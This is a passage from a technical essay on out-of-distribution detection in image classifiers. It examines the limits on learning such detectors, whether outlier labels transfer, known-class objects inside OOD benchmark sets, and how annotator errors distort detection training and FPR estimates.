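| No overlap, and the ID region is convex | not in two or more dimensions | none |
| The same, with the ID data spread smoothly enough to have a density | yes, but only non-uniformly | accept inputs that lie between training examples |

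A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Convexity alone is not enough, because nearly all ID inputs could lie on the edge of a circle. Joining finitely many of them gives a polygon, which misses almost all of the edge.

With a gap or a gradual density, learning becomes uniform if the developers also know a limit on the size of the ID region. Learning may still require an enormous number of examples. Dividing each of ten features into ten intervals gives ten billion cells, and in the worst case the rule needs examples in most of them.

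A gap between house numbers and animals is plausible. A gap between deer and horses is much less plausible, and the gap has to exist in the features that the detector uses. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives an example where those features have no such gap. A network trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which never had to tell cats from dogs, mapped dogs to nearly the same features as cats. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7% on the dogs, barely above chance.

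These impossibility results don't apply directly to AHA or OOD-HF, because both train on OOD examples. Garov and Chaudhuri compare their setting to ordinary two-class learning with every example of one class removed. Labelling examples ⊥ restores some of the missing ones. If future outliers come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, detection is an ordinary classification problem again. Detecting any other outliers still requires an assumption such as a gap.

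### Do labels for one kind of outlier help with another?

Labels can show which features matter for detection, but those features may be specific to one kind of outlier. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a test with four networks trained on ImageNet. For each OOD dataset, the experimenters found the main directions of variation in the combined ID and OOD features and kept the number of directions that gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average.

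The directions didn't transfer to other kinds of outliers. With one of the networks, the 32 directions chosen using ImageNet-OOD, a set of pictures from other classes, improved detection on that dataset but made it significantly worse on textures and iNaturalist photographs. The networks were fixed, so the test doesn't measure what happens when OOD labels also change the features. It does show how a detector can learn something that is true of one kind of outlier but makes it worse at detecting others.

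The experimenters also trained a linear classifier on labeled ID and OOD features, as a stand-in for the best possible detector, but it couldn't clearly separate the harder OOD datasets from ImageNet. The paper calls the remaining error irreducible, which is too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might do better. Still, labels may help little unless training can change the features, as it probably does in AHA and OOD-HF.

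The paper then argues that neither outlier exposure nor an extra "unseen" class fixes the underlying problem. This is a fair objection for kinds of outlier that are not in the training set, but it is hard to reconcile with the large gains both methods achieve on the kinds that are.

The clearest evidence on transfer comes from Bitterwolf and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments. Training on millions of varied outliers greatly improved detection of outliers from new sources, while training a separate ID/OOD output on house numbers alone made it slightly worse.

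A deployed detector will usually meet a mixture of familiar and new outliers. If s is the share of OOD inputs that are of a familiar kind, then

$$\text{FPR} = s\,\text{FPR}_{\text{familiar}} + (1-s)\,\text{FPR}_{\text{new}}$$

The detector trained on house numbers accepts 0% of house numbers and 73% of other OOD inputs. If 90% of the OOD inputs are house numbers, its FPR is 7.3%. An ordinary classifier accepts about 48% of house numbers and two thirds of the rest, so its FPR would be about 50%. The narrow labels lower the overall FPR as long as house numbers make up more than about an eighth of the OOD inputs. But a low overall FPR can hide a serious failure if the new kind of input is the dangerous one.

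### Varied outliers and outliers near the boundary

Suppose pictures have a single feature, ID pictures lie between −1 and 1, and all the labelled outliers are near 10. A detector that accepts everything below 5 separates the two groups perfectly, but it would also accept an outlier at −10. Labelling outliers at 1.5 would move the cutoff much closer to the ID data, but the detector would still accept the outlier at −10. To reject it, the developers need labelled outliers below −1 or a detector that rejects inputs far from the ID data.

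Outliers near the boundary therefore help most when they surround the ID data. Shah's apple-leaf classifier was trained on only 1,600 varied outliers and still detected cars, textures and flowers, so the variety of outliers may matter more than their number. ASAT had problems when OOD inputs resembling CIFAR-10 replaced easy ones, which suggests that labels for distant outliers do little to help a classifier detect close ones.

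The comparisons of selection rules in the AHA and OOD-HF papers can't show how much it helps to select varied examples. Each pool contains one semantic OOD source, and the test uses the same source, so the results don't reward a rule for finding several kinds of outlier. This may put BADGE at a disadvantage, because it favours varied batches but had only one such source to find.

The OOD-HF paper's poor result for near-boundary selection is similarly limited. The detector had only six ⊥ marks to learn from, so its failure doesn't show that OOD pictures near the boundary are less useful than distant ones, or that they would transfer less well.

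### Known classes in the OOD data

The benchmark assigns the label ⊥ by source, so every picture from a scene collection counts as OOD. But a street scene may contain a car, which is a CIFAR-10 class. Bai and colleagues state that their subset of Textures has no categories in common with CIFAR, but don't say this about Places365 or LSUN. Even if the categories didn't overlap, individual pictures could still show objects from CIFAR classes. LSUN's category labels come from a mix of deep learning and human labelling, so people may not have checked every picture.

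Such pictures can make a better detector look worse. Suppose a share c of the OOD test pictures really belong to known classes and look like ordinary ID pictures. A detector that judged every picture correctly by class would accept 95% of them at the usual threshold, so its measured results would be

$$\text{FPR95} = 0.95\,c, \qquad \text{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{c}{2}$$

With c = 5%, this ideal detector would have an FPR95 of 4.75% and an AUROC of 97.5%. Another detector might recognise the collection from its colours or from how the pictures were resized. It would then reject the cars too and get a perfect FPR95 of 0%.

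AHA's FPR95 was 0.02% on LSUN-C and 0.07% on LSUN-R. Either these collections contain almost no recognisable CIFAR-10 objects, or the detector rejects such objects when they appear in LSUN pictures. The published figures can't show which, because the training and test labels follow the same rule.

A real annotator would label some of these pictures "car", which would move them from the detection loss to the classification loss. Training would then push the detector less strongly to reject everything from the collection. Its FPR95 might rise when measured against the benchmark's labels, even though the system had improved.

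### How many ⊥ marks would be wrong?

AHA assumes that every label is correct. Bai and colleagues warn that biased or low-quality labels could make a model worse and recommend vetting crowdsourced labels carefully, but their experiments don't vary label quality. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues did test classifiers trained on partly wrong labels, but the errors were wrong class names, which affect training differently from a wrong ⊥.

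Even a careful annotator can produce many wrong ⊥ marks if OOD pictures are rare. Suppose someone mistakenly marks a share e of known-class pictures ⊥ but recognises every OOD picture. If π is now the OOD share of the pictures sent for labelling, the share of ⊥ marks that are wrong is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{(1-\pi)\,e}{(1-\pi)\,e + \pi}$$

For an annotator who makes this mistake on 1% of known-class pictures, the results are:

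| OOD share of the labelled pictures | Wrong ⊥ marks |
|---|---|
| 43%, as in OOD-HF's top-k selection | 1.3% |
| 10%, random choice from the benchmark mixture | 8.3% |
| 1%, random choice from a pool with rare OOD pictures | 49.7% |

Good selection therefore also makes each ⊥ mark more reliable. The first row is probably too optimistic, however, because all 57 known-class pictures in that batch were noisy, and people may well mistake more than 1% of such pictures for OOD.

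Developers can check the marks by sending only the pictures marked ⊥ to a second annotator. In the last row, 1,000 labels would include about 20 ⊥ marks, so checking them all would add only 2% to the labelling cost. If the two annotators made mistakes independently, requiring both to choose ⊥ would cut the share of wrong marks from 50% to about 1%. The real improvement would be smaller, because a badly blurred photo of a dog could easily fool both of them.

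AHA's search for the crossover should tolerate occasional mistakes. Let K and O be how common known-class and OOD pictures are at some point in the ranking, and suppose annotators also give a share e′ of OOD pictures a class name. Class names and ⊥ marks are then equally common where

$$(1-2e)\,K = (1-2e')\,O$$

If both error rates are equal and below one half, the search's target crossover does not change. If e is 5% and e′ is zero, it shifts only slightly, to where OOD pictures are 90% as common as known-class ones.

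### What a wrong ⊥ does to the loss

Suppose people label 1,000 random pictures from the benchmark mixture, of which 400 are ordinary, 500 are noisy and 100 show house numbers. They correctly mark the house numbers ⊥ but mistakenly mark five noisy dogs ⊥ too, so 5 of the 105 ⊥ marks, or about 5%, are wrong. The table uses the loss shared by AHA and OOD-HF and the noisy dog from the earlier examples, which has a detector output of −0.5.

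| Label on the noisy dog | Classification loss | Detection loss | Direct effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.56 | none | lead of "dog" over "cat" grows |
| ⊥ | none | σ(−0.5) = 0.38 | detector output falls |

Losing five of the 900 class names hardly affects classification, but the effect on detection could be much larger. If the code follows the published formula, which averages ⊥ and ID pictures separately, the five mistakes together weigh as much as about 1,190 of the 25,000 ID training pictures.

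Whether they do any harm depends on which pictures the annotators got wrong. With a share ε of wrong marks, the ideal detector accepts a picture x when

$$p_{\text{in}}(x) > (1-\varepsilon)\,p_\bot(x) + \varepsilon\,p_{\text{mistake}}(x)$$

where p_in, p_⊥ and p_mistake describe how common x is among ID pictures, true OOD pictures and the annotators' mistakes. If the mistakes are a random sample of ordinary ID pictures, p_mistake equals p_in. The condition then simplifies to p_in(x) > p_⊥(x), exactly as it would without mistakes. The wrong marks make training noisier, but the 25,000 correctly labelled pictures keep the ideal decision the same.

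This is consistent with SAL's results, which showed good detection even when about a third of the examples it treated as outliers were actually in-distribution (ID). SAL used a logarithmic detection loss, but randomly mistaking ID examples for outliers doesn't change the ideal ranking under that loss either.

Noisy pictures lack this protection because the original training set contains almost nothing like them. A noisy picture of a dog looks nothing like a house number, so its p_⊥(x) is close to zero. With 5 wrong marks out of 105, the ideal detector refuses the picture if it is more than 21 times as typical of the mistakes as of the ID training pictures. The detector would accept a slightly noisy dog but could easily refuse a very noisy one. If the mistakes are typical of noisy pictures in general, an annotator who gets only 1% of them wrong could teach the detector to refuse many of the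 rest.

A real network may not learn such a sharp distinction from five pictures and might just memorise them. WOODS shows the danger at the other extreme, since its detector learned to reject most of the noisy pictures in its unlabelled pool.

The 495 noisy pictures with correct class names don't help the detector, because its loss doesn't include them. Adding all the named wild pictures to the ID half of the detection loss wouldn't be enough. Noisy pictures would make up 1.9% of the ID half but 4.8% of the ⊥ half, so the ideal detector would still refuse the noisiest ones. Giving the named wild pictures half of the weight in the ID half would raise the noisy share there to about 28%, which would easily outweigh the five mistakes.

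The opposite mistake, such as labeling a deer "horse", removes a useful example from the detection loss and adds a mislabeled one to the classification loss. The network then becomes more confident that deer are horses. If the developers have also added named wild pictures to the ID half, the detector learns to accept deer as well.

### Wrong labels and the FPR limit

Threshold-only adjustment and ASAT use reviewers' answers to estimate the FPR, so mistakes also affect their safety limit. Suppose reviewers mark a share e of ID inputs ⊥, whatever the detector's score. On average, the estimate becomes

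$$\widehat{\text{FPR}} = \frac{\pi\,\text{FPR} + (1-\pi)\,e\,\text{TPR}}{\pi + (1-\pi)\,e}$$

where π is again the OOD share of all inputs. Take a detector with a TPR of 95% and a true FPR of 5%, and reviewers who make this mistake 1% of the time. If 20% of inputs are OOD, the estimate is 8.5%. If only 1% are OOD, it is 49.8%, because half of the supposed OOD inputs are ID inputs that the detector rightly accepts. To get the estimate down to 5%, the system would have to refuse about 90% of ID inputs, even without a safety margin.

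This error makes the system far too cautious. The opposite error, giving OOD inputs a class name, can let more of them through. Suppose the detector accepts 5 of 100 OOD inputs because they closely resemble known classes, and reviewers give 4 of those 5 a class name for the same reason. The estimated FPR is then 1 in 96, or about 1%, when the true FPR is 5%. The system would lower its threshold and accept more OOD inputs while its estimate stayed below the limit.
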